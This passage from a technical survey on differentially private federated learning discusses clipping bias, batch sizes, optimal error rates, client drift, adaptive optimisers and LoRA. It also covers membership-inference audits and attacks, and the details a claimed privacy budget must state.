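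With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a gradient of −9 becomes −1. The gradients then balance at w ≈ 0.11, where 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.1 × 1, and the model settles there however long the client trains.

Raising the threshold C reduces this bias but increases the noise proportionally. The table shows both errors at a learning rate of 0.1 for the small client from the accounting section. That client has 1,000 records and needs z = 33 for 0.63-GDP over 10,000 steps.

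| Threshold C | Where the model settles on average | Bias | Standard deviation from the noise | Total error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The best of these thresholds is 6, although it still clips the gradient of every patient who was in hospital. A client with 10,000 records needs only z = 4, so its noise at C = 9 is about 0.08 and lowering the threshold would help almost nothing. With more parameters, the best threshold falls again because each parameter receives noise in proportion to C.

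The client can also change the model so that fewer gradients exceed the threshold. *Optimal Strategies* describes networks that use tempered sigmoids, functions with a bounded output, instead of the usual unbounded activation functions. This keeps gradients smaller, so clipping discards less information.

### Larger batches

At a given noise multiplier z, larger batches greatly reduce the noise. Malekmohammadi and colleagues point out that the noise variance in an update from one pass over the data falls as 1/B³, where B is the batch size, because the variance per step falls as 1/B² and the number of steps falls as 1/B. But a larger batch also raises the sampling rate, so the client needs a higher z for the same privacy guarantee, which cancels much of the gain.

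These are the noise scales s on the average gradient that give the client with 10,000 records 0.63-GDP, according to the limit formula:

| Batch size | Noise s for 10,000 steps | Noise s for 100 passes over the data |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.065 | 0.097 (40,000 steps) |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.040 (10,000 steps) |
| 400 | 0.034 | 0.018 (2,500 steps) |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 400 records lowers the noise by 15% if the number of steps is fixed, but takes four times the computation. If the number of passes over the data is fixed instead, the noise per step falls by more than half, but the client takes only a quarter as many steps and needs four times the learning rate to move the model equally far. With that higher learning rate, the accumulated noise is about a tenth lower. Very small batches are wasteful, but this client would gain little from batches larger than a few hundred records.

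### The best possible rates for convex losses

Some of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable. Lowy and Razaviyayn study how small this loss can be when patients trust only their own hospital, so that everything the hospital sends out must be (ε, δ)-differentially private for each record. They measure the loss in accuracy by the excess risk, the model's expected loss on new data minus the lowest that any model could reach.

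Take K clients with m records each, all drawn from the same distribution, and a convex loss with bounded gradients. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best achievable excess risk is

1/√(mK) + √p/(ε·m·√K).

The first term is the ordinary error from having only mK records, and the second is the error added by the privacy noise. For strongly convex losses, both terms are squared, giving 1/(mK) + p/(ε²m²K).

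Lowy and Razaviyayn reach these rates with a simple method. In each round, every client sends one noisy batch gradient and the server takes a step. The final model is a weighted average of the models from all rounds. They also prove lower bounds showing that no method with the same guarantee can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors on the hardest problems of this kind.

The privacy term is no larger than the ordinary error if the number of parameters, p, is at most ε²m, where m is the number of records per client. With ten clients, 10,000 records each and ε = 1, a model with 100 parameters has an ordinary error of 0.0032 and a privacy term of 0.00032. A convex model with a million parameters would have a privacy term of 0.032, ten times the ordinary error.

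Accuracy is also lower because the clients don't trust the server. If they trusted a central party with their data, the privacy term would be √p/(ε·m·K), smaller by a factor of √K. Lowy and Razaviyayn show that a trusted shuffler can recover this factor by mixing up the clients' messages so that the server can't tell who sent which.

Less is known about the accuracy cost when clients have different data. For smooth convex losses, the accelerated algorithm has the same ordinary error as before, but its privacy term is the earlier one raised to the power 4/5. In the example with 100 parameters, this increases the privacy term from 0.00032 to about 0.0016. The lower bound is smaller, so a better method may exist.

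### Error against communication rounds

In May 2026, Auddy and colleagues published bounds for a different measure, the squared distance between the trained parameters and the ones that minimise the expected loss. They assume a strongly convex expected loss. With n = mK records in total, spread evenly over the clients, and μ-GDP for every client towards the server, the best rate is about

p/n + K·p²/(n²μ²),

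again up to constants and logarithms. The first term is the usual error of estimating p parameters from n records.

The second term is the variance of the averaged privacy noise. It has one factor of p because every parameter receives noise, and another because gradients get longer in larger models, so Auddy and colleagues let the clipping threshold grow as √p to ensure that clipping rarely matters. With K clients holding m records each, the term is p²/(K·m²μ²), so doubling every client's records cuts it to a quarter, while doubling the number of clients halves it. The privacy term is larger than the ordinary error when m is below p/μ², which is about 250 records per client for 100 parameters and μ = 0.63.

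Auddy and colleagues compare noisy versions of federated SGD (FedSGD) and federated averaging (FedAvg) with two methods of their own. Both start with one round of FedAvg. FedHybrid then continues with FedSGD, while FedNewton takes a single Newton step, in which each client uses the curvature of its loss to move towards the minimum.

| Method | Communication rounds | Bound on the squared error |
|---|---|---|
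| FedSGD | On the order of log(np) | p/n + K·p²·log(np)/(μ²n²) |
| FedHybrid | On the order of log K | p/n + K·p²·log K/(μ²n²) |
| FedAvg, R rounds of τ steps | A fixed number R | p/n + K²p²/n² + K·p²·Rτ/(μ²n²) |
| FedNewton | 2 | p/n + K·p²/(μ²n²) |

FedAvg's additional term K²p²/n² is the bias from averaging separately trained models. With 100,000 records and 100 parameters, it stays below the ordinary error for up to about 32 clients. FedNewton removes most of this bias, which raises the limit to about 100 clients, or fewer if the privacy target is strict or the clients take many local steps. To set FedNewton's noise scale, each client needs a lower bound on the curvature, which is available for regularised logistic regression but not for neural networks.

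Their simulations are consistent with this ordering. As they divided 20,000 records among more clients, FedAvg's error rose steeply while the errors of the other three methods stayed fairly stable. They set the clipping threshold from the clients' own gradients and did not include the resulting leak in their privacy accounting.

They describe FedSGD, FedHybrid and FedNewton as nearly optimal because a lower bound matches these rates up to logarithmic factors. That bound covers only procedures that use fresh records in every round, but the methods in the table reuse theirs, so it does not rule out a better method that reuses records.

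### How many local steps to take

Theory and experiments seem to disagree about local steps. Malekmohammadi and colleagues bound the squared length of the gradient that training reaches after T rounds. For clients that all take τ local steps, the part of the bound that describes progress is

12/(11τ − 7) · (f(w₀) − f*)/(Tη),

where f(w₀) is the starting loss and f* is the lowest possible one. More local steps appear to help, because τ is in the denominator. But the theorem also limits the learning rate η, to roughly 1/(12LKτ^2.5) for K clients and an L-smooth loss. At the highest permitted rate, the bound therefore grows as τ^1.5. The remaining terms, which cover noise and differences between clients, also improve with fewer steps.

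Heikkilä's experiments favoured a local epoch over a single step, though the privacy parameter ε was unproven. Heikkilä calls this a mismatch between theory and practice. It probably arises because the bound forces clients that take many local steps to make each step tiny, but clients in experiments don't take such small steps.

The comparisons also fix different quantities. *Optimal Strategies*, which favours one local step per round, fixes the total number of noisy steps, so communicating after every step doesn't weaken privacy and keeps the clients' models close to each other. Heikkilä fixed the number of rounds, so taking more local steps per round meant more training overall.

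The short form of the noise formula shows why extra steps can help in that case. At a fixed μ, the noise per step grows as √(Tτ). Within a round, the gradients of τ steps add up roughly in proportion to τ, while the noise adds up as √τ × √(Tτ), which is also proportional to τ. The ratio of progress to noise in each round therefore stays the same as τ increases, but the client gets further per round, without the instability that a higher learning rate might cause.

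More training steps improve accuracy only while the model is far from the minimum. Near the minimum, extra steps bring no progress, but the client still has to add more noise at every step to keep the same privacy guarantee. In the FedSGD bound by Auddy and colleagues, the effect of the starting point shrinks by a constant factor with each step, while the variance of the privacy noise grows in proportion to the number of steps. In their simulations of logistic regression, the error accordingly fell at first and then rose. At μ = 2, it stayed close to the non-private error for short runs and rose sharply above it after about 100 steps.

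Their analysis also suggests how many steps are enough. For ten clients with 10,000 records each, 100 parameters, and a logistic regression with Λ = 0.01, their formula gives about 2,500 steps over all the records.

### Clients with different data

If the clients' data differ, local steps cause a further error called client drift. Suppose one hospital's loss is 3w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and another's is (w − 8)²/2, which is lowest at w = 8. Their average loss is lowest at w = 2. If both hospitals train until they reach their own minima, the server averages 0 and 8 and gets 4. Repeating the round gives 4 again, even without privacy noise.

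DP-SCAFFOLD, which Noble and colleagues developed, corrects each local step. Every client stores c_i, the average of its noisy gradients from the last round in which it took part, and the server maintains c, the average over all clients. The client then updates its model by

w ← w − η·(g̃ − c_i + c).

In the example, the hospitals' gradients at w = 2 are 6 and −6, and their average is 0. Each hospital subtracts its own gradient and adds the average, so both stay at 2. The corrections use only noisy gradients, so they cause no further privacy loss, but clients have to send twice as much data.

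For convex losses, Noble and colleagues prove a bound for DP-SCAFFOLD without the terms for differences between clients that appear in their bound for private federated averaging. The privacy term is the same for both methods. They also tested how many local steps to take at ε = 3. The test used artificial data with ten classes and 100 very different clients, of which the server chose 5% in each round. With the noise per step fixed, the privacy budget determined how many rounds were possible:

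| Local steps per round | Rounds within the budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 542 | 27.4% |
| 5 | 488 | 45.5% |
| 10 | 428 | 43.5% |
| 20 | 324 | 42.5% |
| 40 | 72 | 21.8% |

A few local steps worked much better than one, but 40 steps used up the privacy budget too quickly. These values of ε apply to an outsider who sees only the shared models. Against the server, the rule by Noble and colleagues gives an ε about 45 times as large. For more than one local step, even the outsider's ε relies on the faulty argument about shared noise from the previous section, so the table makes longer local training look better than it is by an unknown amount.

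### Large models

In *DP-FedAdamW*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared DP-SCAFFOLD with plain private averaging on larger networks, and the difference in accuracy varied widely. When clients' data differed greatly, DP-SCAFFOLD raised the accuracy of a pre-trained image transformer on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from 13.4% to 64.7%. It lowered the accuracy of a smaller network on CIFAR-10 from 60.4% to 59.0%.

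Their own method adapts AdamW, a version of Adam common in the training of transformers. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of its average squared gradient. Privacy noise adds (zC/B)² to every one of these averages. In a model with a million parameters, batches of 16 and z = 1, this addition is at least 3,900 times the average squared entry of the clipped gradient. All parameters then get nearly the same step size, and Adam loses its advantage. Liu and colleagues make three changes:

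- The client subtracts (zC/B)² from the average squared gradient before taking the root.
- Clients share these averages through the server, but only one number for each layer or attention head, so the messages hardly grow.
- Each local step includes half of the average step from the previous round, which counteracts drift.

With very different clients and a large image transformer, they obtained these accuracies:

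| Dataset and ε | Private federated averaging | Best other method | DP-FedAdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 66.5% | 71.6% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 88.0% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | 20.7% | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 3 | 45.3% | 48.8% | 52.5% |

DP-FedAdamW's advantage is largest at ε = 1, where the noise is strongest. Removing any one of its three changes to AdamW lowered accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by 2.6 to 3.4 points. On text, most of the gain came from AdamW itself. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, private averaging reached 49.1% accuracy, no better than guessing, while unmodified AdamW reached 91.0% and DP-FedAdamW reached 91.2%. Liu and colleagues use the same privacy accounting as Noble and colleagues, so their ε also describes protection against an outsider, and protection against the server is weaker.

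#### Training fewer parameters

A client can also reduce p by keeping a pre-trained network fixed and training only a small number of parameters. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the client leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns an addition BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and B has 8 columns, this cuts the trainable parameters from a million to 16,000. With the same noise per parameter, the noise vector is about eight times shorter.

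Tran, Milanova and Patterson (2026), in *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization*, explain why the benefit can be smaller than this. The server usually averages the A and B matrices separately, but the product of the averages is not the average of the products. If one client has A = B = 1 and another has A = B = 3, the average of the products is 5 and the product of the averages is 4. Noise in both matrices makes the error worse, because multiplying them also multiplies the noise in one by the noise in the other.

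Earlier researchers avoided the problem by freezing one of the two matrices, which limits what the model can learn. Tran and colleagues instead have the server multiply each client's matrices, average the products, and split the result into two new matrices while adding noise. Their method requires a trusted server, so it doesn't suit hospitals that need protection from the server. For them, freezing one matrix and adding noise at every local step remains the simpler choice.

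The smallest option is a linear classifier on fixed features. *Optimal Strategies* cites work in which such a classifier, using features from a mathematical transform, was more accurate than the best deep networks trained with DP-SGD at the time.

### A medical example

Tertulino and Alencar (2026), in *A robust framework for secure cardiovascular risk prediction*, trained a small network to identify patients at high risk of heart disease. They simulated five hospitals with about 6,000 artificial patients each. The hospitals used DP-SGD with C = 1 and z = 1, and the server combined their updates with Adam. The F1 score combines the share of high-risk patients found with the share of high-risk predictions that are correct. It was 0.84 without noise and 0.78 with noise, at ε ≈ 13.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

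The stated ε of 13.4 is plausible for the reported settings. Batches of 32 give a sampling rate of q ≈ 0.0053, and 100 rounds of five local epochs make about 93,750 steps. A rough Rényi calculation gives ε ≈ 12 under add/remove adjacency, so the stated value is slightly conservative. The guarantee is still weak because, under a Gaussian approximation, it corresponds to about 2.1-GDP (Gaussian differential privacy), which allows an attacker to detect up to 69% of members at a 5% false alarm rate.

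Two details of the training may further weaken the privacy guarantee. Tertulino and Alencar describe dividing each local dataset into batches, whereas the privacy accountant assumes Poisson sampling. With z = 1 and almost 190 steps per epoch, the noise is in the range where audits found large gaps in privacy between shuffled and Poisson-sampled batches. Tertulino and Alencar also scaled the input features using statistics of the combined dataset, which real hospitals would have to compute privately.

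The accuracy loss of 0.06 may not hold for a hospital's records. The patients are artificial, the model has only six inputs, and the labels follow fixed rules, such as a systolic blood pressure above 140, which makes them more predictable than real diagnoses.

### Why small clients lose most

The bounds by Auddy and colleagues also show how much each client contributes. A client with m_i records counts as if it had the smaller of m_i and about m_i²μ²/(p·log n) records without privacy. For 100 parameters, μ = 0.63 and 100,000 records in total, and leaving out constants, this gives:

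| Records of the client | Effective number of records |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 345 |
| 100 | 3.5 |

When privacy is the main limit on accuracy, a client with a tenth as many records as another contributes a hundredth as much, because its average gradient needs ten times as much noise.

Setting the noise client by client gives the patients of small clients the same guarantee as everyone else, but moves the cost to accuracy. For 0.63-GDP, the hospital with 10,000 records needs noise of 0.04 on its average gradient, and a clinic with 1,000 records needs 0.33. The server then has to decide how much weight the clinic gets:

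| Weights | Clinic's weight | Noise on the combined gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.17 |
| By number of records | 9% | 0.047 |
| By 1/variance of the noise | 1.4% | 0.040 |

With equal weights, the combined gradient has four times the noise of the hospital's own. Malekmohammadi and colleagues show that weighting by the inverse of the noise variance minimises the noise. However, the clinic's patients then hardly influence the model. They still benefit from it if they resemble the hospital's patients, but if they differ, the model may serve them poorly and the clinic has used its privacy budget for little benefit.

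The server also needs the noise variances. Earlier methods weighted clients by the ε they reported, which ignores batch size and gives too much weight to any client that overstates its ε. Malekmohammadi and colleagues instead estimate the noise from the updates. Their method, Robust-HDP, assumes that without noise the updates would share a few directions, so it separates this shared part from the rest and treats the rest as noise. It uses only updates that are already differentially private, so it causes no further privacy loss.

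In a test with 20 clients that had similar data but different privacy targets and batch sizes, the method produced a combined noise variance of 0.27, the same as with perfect knowledge of each client's noise. Weighting by reported ε gave 1.02. The method was less reliable with 60 clients whose handwritten digits covered different classes. It was the most accurate of four methods for five of nine distributions of privacy targets, and for the other four it trailed the best by 0.2 to 3.7 points.

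## What attacks and audits show, and what the guarantee leaves out

A privacy accountant computes an upper bound on the privacy loss ε of a training run. An audit converts the error rates of a successful attack on the same run into a lower bound, because the loss must be at least large enough to permit the attack. Audits exposed the false claims for shuffled batches in this way. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that bugs in proofs and deployments can also make a claimed ε false.

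### From error rates to a bound on ε

In a standard audit, the auditor trains many models, half of them with a planted record called a canary, and tries to tell which ones saw it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of models with the canary that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of models without it that the attack flags. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ, so

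ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Applying the same argument to the models that the attack does not flag gives a second bound, ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR)), and the auditor keeps the larger of the two. The true rates are unknown, so *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of user-level privacy, replaces the TPR with a lower confidence limit and the FPR with an upper one. The Clopper–Pearson method computes such limits exactly from the number of hits and trials. An auditor can also fix ε and solve for δ. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) treats a lower bound on either parameter as evidence of a violation if it exceeds the claimed value.

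In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited researchers to attack models that four clients had trained to predict the seed colour of soybean plants from 125,767 gene variants. The clients added noise during local training. The attacker was the server, colluding with one client. It could query each client's model but not read the parameters, and it had some plant records of its own. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) combined seven membership tests with the model's loss on each record. For one client with 13 known members and 103 known non-members, this attack found 4 members at ε = 200 with at most one false alarm.

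1. The observed rates are 4/13 = 0.308 and 1/103 = 0.0097. Their ratio is about 32, which would give ε ≈ 3.5.
2. With 97.5% confidence for each limit, the TPR is at least 0.091 and the FPR at most 0.053.
3. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the lower bound is ln((0.091 − 0.00001)/0.053) ≈ 0.54.

The bound of 0.54 is far below the claimed 200. The bound is only an illustration, because all 116 records were tested on a single trained model. A formal audit would repeat the training with and without a chosen record.

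### Why a failed attack proves little

*UniAud* (2025) notes that the number of observations limits the ε an auditor can report, even if every guess is correct. If Bertoli's attack had found all 13 members without a false alarm, the same calculation would have given only ε ≥ 3.1. With 200 models of each kind, a flawless attack would give a lower bound of about 4.0. To show that ε ≥ 10 with this method, an auditor would need more than 80,000 training runs of each kind.

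At ε = 10, Bertoli's attack found none of the 13 members at the same false alarm limit. But an attack that detects 20% of members would miss all 13 in about one test in 18.

The measured leak also depends on the attack. Bertoli's simpler test, which used only the loss, found 12 of the 13 members when the client added no noise and none at ε = 200. An auditor with only this test would have concluded that the weak noise had stopped the leak, although the combined attack still found four members.

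Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, reproduced a similar case with HAMP, a defence that hides a model's confidence in its predictions but has no differential privacy guarantee. A later attack checked only whether the model still predicted the right label for 18 shifted and mirrored versions of a picture, which does not require confidence scores. It detected 28.5% of the planted records while flagging 0.1% of non-members.

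### What attackers recovered from local training

Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, studied an attacker who sees one phone's model before and after local training, as an honest-but-curious server would. They extracted the next-word model from Google's Gboard keyboard and trained it on 16 to 256 text messages of four words each. The model's last layer has one bias for each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary. Training generally moves the biases of typed words in one direction and those of other words in the opposite direction, so the attacker can tell which words the user typed.

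The attacker recovers the word order by having the trained model build sentences from these words and keeping the sentences that training made much more probable. This cannot recover names and slang that are missing from the dictionary.

Suliman and Leith then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the gradient at every local step. When σ was 0.001 or more, the noise also moved the biases of many unused words in the same direction as those of used words. In one test, the attack returned about 600 words, of which only about 300 were in the messages. But the biases of these 300 had moved furthest, so the attacker could discard words with small changes. With this filter, the attack worked almost as well at σ = 0.1 as without noise.

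They conclude that differential privacy is not an effective defence against their attack, but their experiment does not test this. The client never clips its gradients, so nothing limits the influence of one message, and the noise gives no finite ε.

Clipping alone would not have made the guarantee useful either. With C = 1 and batches of 32, noise of 0.1 on the average gradient corresponds to z = 3.2. A client with 256 messages draws an eighth of them in each step. If each message counts as one record, the limit formula gives about 3-GDP after 100 passes and 9.4-GDP after 1,000, within a single round. The theory therefore predicts little protection for a message in this setting, and even less for a word that occurs in many messages.

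#### Membership attacks against clipped and noisy training

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, tested four clients that clipped their gradients and trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8.6 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The server had access to all the model parameters and tried to distinguish records in the training data from records outside it. Random guessing would be right half of the time.

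In the passive attack, the server only observes. In the active attack, it isolates one client from the others' updates and alters the model to raise the model's loss on a candidate record. If the client holds that record, its training quickly lowers the loss again. The proof also covers the active attack, because clipping limits a record's influence whatever model the server sends.

| Data | Model accuracy, without and with noise | Passive attack, without and with noise | Active attack, without and with noise |
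|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 82%, 68% | 84%, 58% | 91%, 53% |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | 84%, 65% | 71%, 51% | 82%, 62% |
| Texas100 (hospital discharges) | 56%, 48% | 65%, 55% | 71%, 59% |

The noise greatly weakened both attacks. If the guarantee follows a Gaussian curve, ε = 8.6 corresponds to about 1.8-GDP, which permits an attack accuracy of up to 81%. The best attack in the table reaches 62%.

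That comparison may overstate the protection that noise provides. On CIFAR-100 with noise, the active attack did worse than the passive one, even though an active server can do everything a passive one can. This suggests that the attack was poorly adapted to noisy training. Average accuracy can also obscure a serious leak. An attacker who recognised 12% of the members with certainty and guessed in all other cases would be right only 53% of the time.

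#### The cost of stopping the attack

In the soybean test, Bertoli's attack also classified each of 73 records by which client, if any, held it. It was correct for 53% of them without noise, 38% at ε = 200 and 25% at ε = 10, while random assignment would be correct for about 26%.

At the noise level that stopped the attack, the trained models had learned too little to be useful. In a separate simulation of 50 federated rounds, the classifier reached about 93% accuracy without noise and 80% to 85% at ε = 200. At ε = 10, accuracy was only 16% to 47%, depending on the number of local epochs, whereas guessing among the four colours would give about 25%. Datasets with few plants and many gene variants are an unusually hard case, because the model easily memorises the records and each one needs strong noise to hide it.

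### Two readings of the gap

Measured values of ε are usually well below the proven ones. Either real attackers can learn less than the proven bound allows, or the attacks used to measure ε are too weak to detect all the leakage.

Modi and colleagues present evidence for both readings. They trained image classifiers centrally, with Poisson sampling and a proven ε of 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For each audit they trained 200 models with a canary and 200 without, and the auditor saw only the final model. They then repeated the audits with a filter that, after every pass over the data, drops the records in each class with the largest gradient entries.

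| Canary | Data | Measured ε | Measured ε with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture altered to mislead the model | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Picture altered to mislead the model | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Ordinary picture with a wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Ordinary picture with a wrong label | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Artificial picture unlike the training data | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Artificial picture unlike the training data | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |

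These values are estimates because Modi and colleagues chose the best attack threshold after seeing the results and fitted a Gaussian curve. These choices can raise the measured ε above what the runs strictly establish.

The filter leaves the proven ε at 10 because it scores each record using only that record and the current noisy model. Two datasets that differ in one record still differ in at most one after the filter removes the highest-scoring records from each, so the usual composition proof applies. Modi and colleagues say that either the filtered training is more private than the theory shows, or existing audits miss some privacy leakage.

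The bound may be pessimistic because ordinary attackers cannot choose a record's gradient at every step, and many see only the final model. But Modi and colleagues also point out that audits with stronger attackers, including audits of hidden local steps, have come within 30% of the proven ε. Membership attacks on federated training could also improve. *United We Defend* (2026) describes attacks in which the server or another client follows the models from round to round, which gives the attacker more information than the final model alone.

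For an ordinary patient, the proven bound probably overstates the privacy loss, but nobody can yet say by how much. A hospital cannot take back updates it has sent, and the server's operator can store them and try new attacks years later. The hospital should therefore base its promise to patients on the proven bound and use audits to look for mistakes in its software.

### What the guarantee does not cover

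Record-level privacy, which NIST calls *event-level privacy*, weakens in proportion to the number of records a person has. For the 10,000-record run, the worst case is:

| Records of one person at the client | μ | Highest detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 35% |
| 5 | 3.15 | 93% |
| 10 | 6.3 | More than 99.99% |

With random batches, a person's ten records enter ten times as many batches as one record does. If their gradients all point the same way, the Gaussian approximation still gives almost exactly ten times the μ. A client with 10,000 scans, ten from each patient, would therefore need z ≈ 33 instead of 4 to give each patient 0.63-GDP. This is the same z as for the client with 1,000 records, because the 10,000 scans come from only 1,000 people.

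A reader who knows only ε = 2.6 and δ = 10⁻⁵ cannot make this calculation. For ten records, the general rule for groups gives ε = 26 and a δ of more than 100,000, which is meaningless as a probability.

Copies of a record at other clients weaken protection more slowly than copies at the same client, because each client adds independent noise. If two hospitals hold the same patient's record and each provides 0.63-GDP, the patient's combined guarantee is √2 × 0.63 ≈ 0.89-GDP against a server that sees both hospitals' updates. With ten hospitals, it is 2.0-GDP.

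The guarantee for a patient's own record does not limit what an attacker can infer about the patient from a relative's record. If the patient's sister has the same inherited gene variant and her record is also in the training data, removing the patient's record leaves the sister's in place, and an attacker may infer something about the patient from it.

The guarantee also permits conclusions about whole groups. Near and Darais (2023) explain in NIST's draft guidelines on differential privacy that any harm to a person from a private analysis could have occurred even if that person had not contributed data. A model may therefore reveal that a hospital treats many patients with a certain disease.

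Naseri and colleagues tested this kind of leak on a model that clients trained to recognise gender from photographs of faces. The attacker tried to infer whether a client's batches contained people of a particular race. The attacker computed example updates from photographs with and without that property and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Record-level noise at ε = 10.7 did not significantly reduce the attack's success, because many of the client's records shared the property.

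Adding noise to the updates also does not protect records from the client that holds them. A hospital employee with access to the database, or a thief who copies it, can read a patient's file without attacking the model. Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee.

The stated ε often excludes the privacy loss from trial runs. Naseri and colleagues first looked for a privacy budget that gave acceptable accuracy, then ran their attacks at that setting. Modi and colleagues chose their learning rates by searching for the highest test accuracy. If a hospital makes ten trial runs at 0.63-GDP each and keeps the best model, the total privacy loss can reach √10 × 0.63 ≈ 2.0-GDP, even if the hospital compares the models on public data. Comparing them on private records would add to the loss.

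### What a claimed ε must come with

NIST published the final version of its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). In its announcement, NIST says the guidelines should help organisations assess claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody in a database can be re-identified.

The draft by Near and Darais shows that two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if their δ differs, or if one protects a single record and the other a whole person. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) tests whether an attacker can tell which of two datasets a client holds. An ε from that test applies to the client's entire dataset, so it cannot be directly compared with a record-level ε.

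For noisy local training, a claim needs at least six further details. The 10,000-record run shows how much each can matter:

| Detail | The run as described | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unit protected | One record: 0.63-GDP | A person with ten records: 6.3-GDP |
| Adjacency | Substitution: 0.63-GDP | Add/remove: about 0.25-GDP |
| Observer | The server: 0.63-GDP | Someone with access to the client's database: no guarantee |
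| δ | 10⁻⁵: ε ≈ 2.6 | 10⁻³: ε ≈ 1.8 |
| Sampling | Secret random batches: 0.63-GDP | Batches in a fixed order: 5-GDP |
| Period | All 200 rounds: 0.63-GDP | One round: about 0.045-GDP |

A hospital can publish its exact number of records under substitution, which NIST calls *bounded differential privacy*, but would have to protect that number under add/remove.

Federated learning software may compute ε anew in each round, which makes it easy to overlook the period that ε covers. A hospital that reports the privacy loss from only one round of a 200-round run understates μ for the whole run by a factor of about 14, the square root of 200.

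Even with correct parameters, the privacy guarantee holds only if the code is correct. Near and Darais compare implementing differential privacy to implementing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and recommend using existing libraries where possible. The client should report the library and privacy accountant it used, and the accountant's settings.
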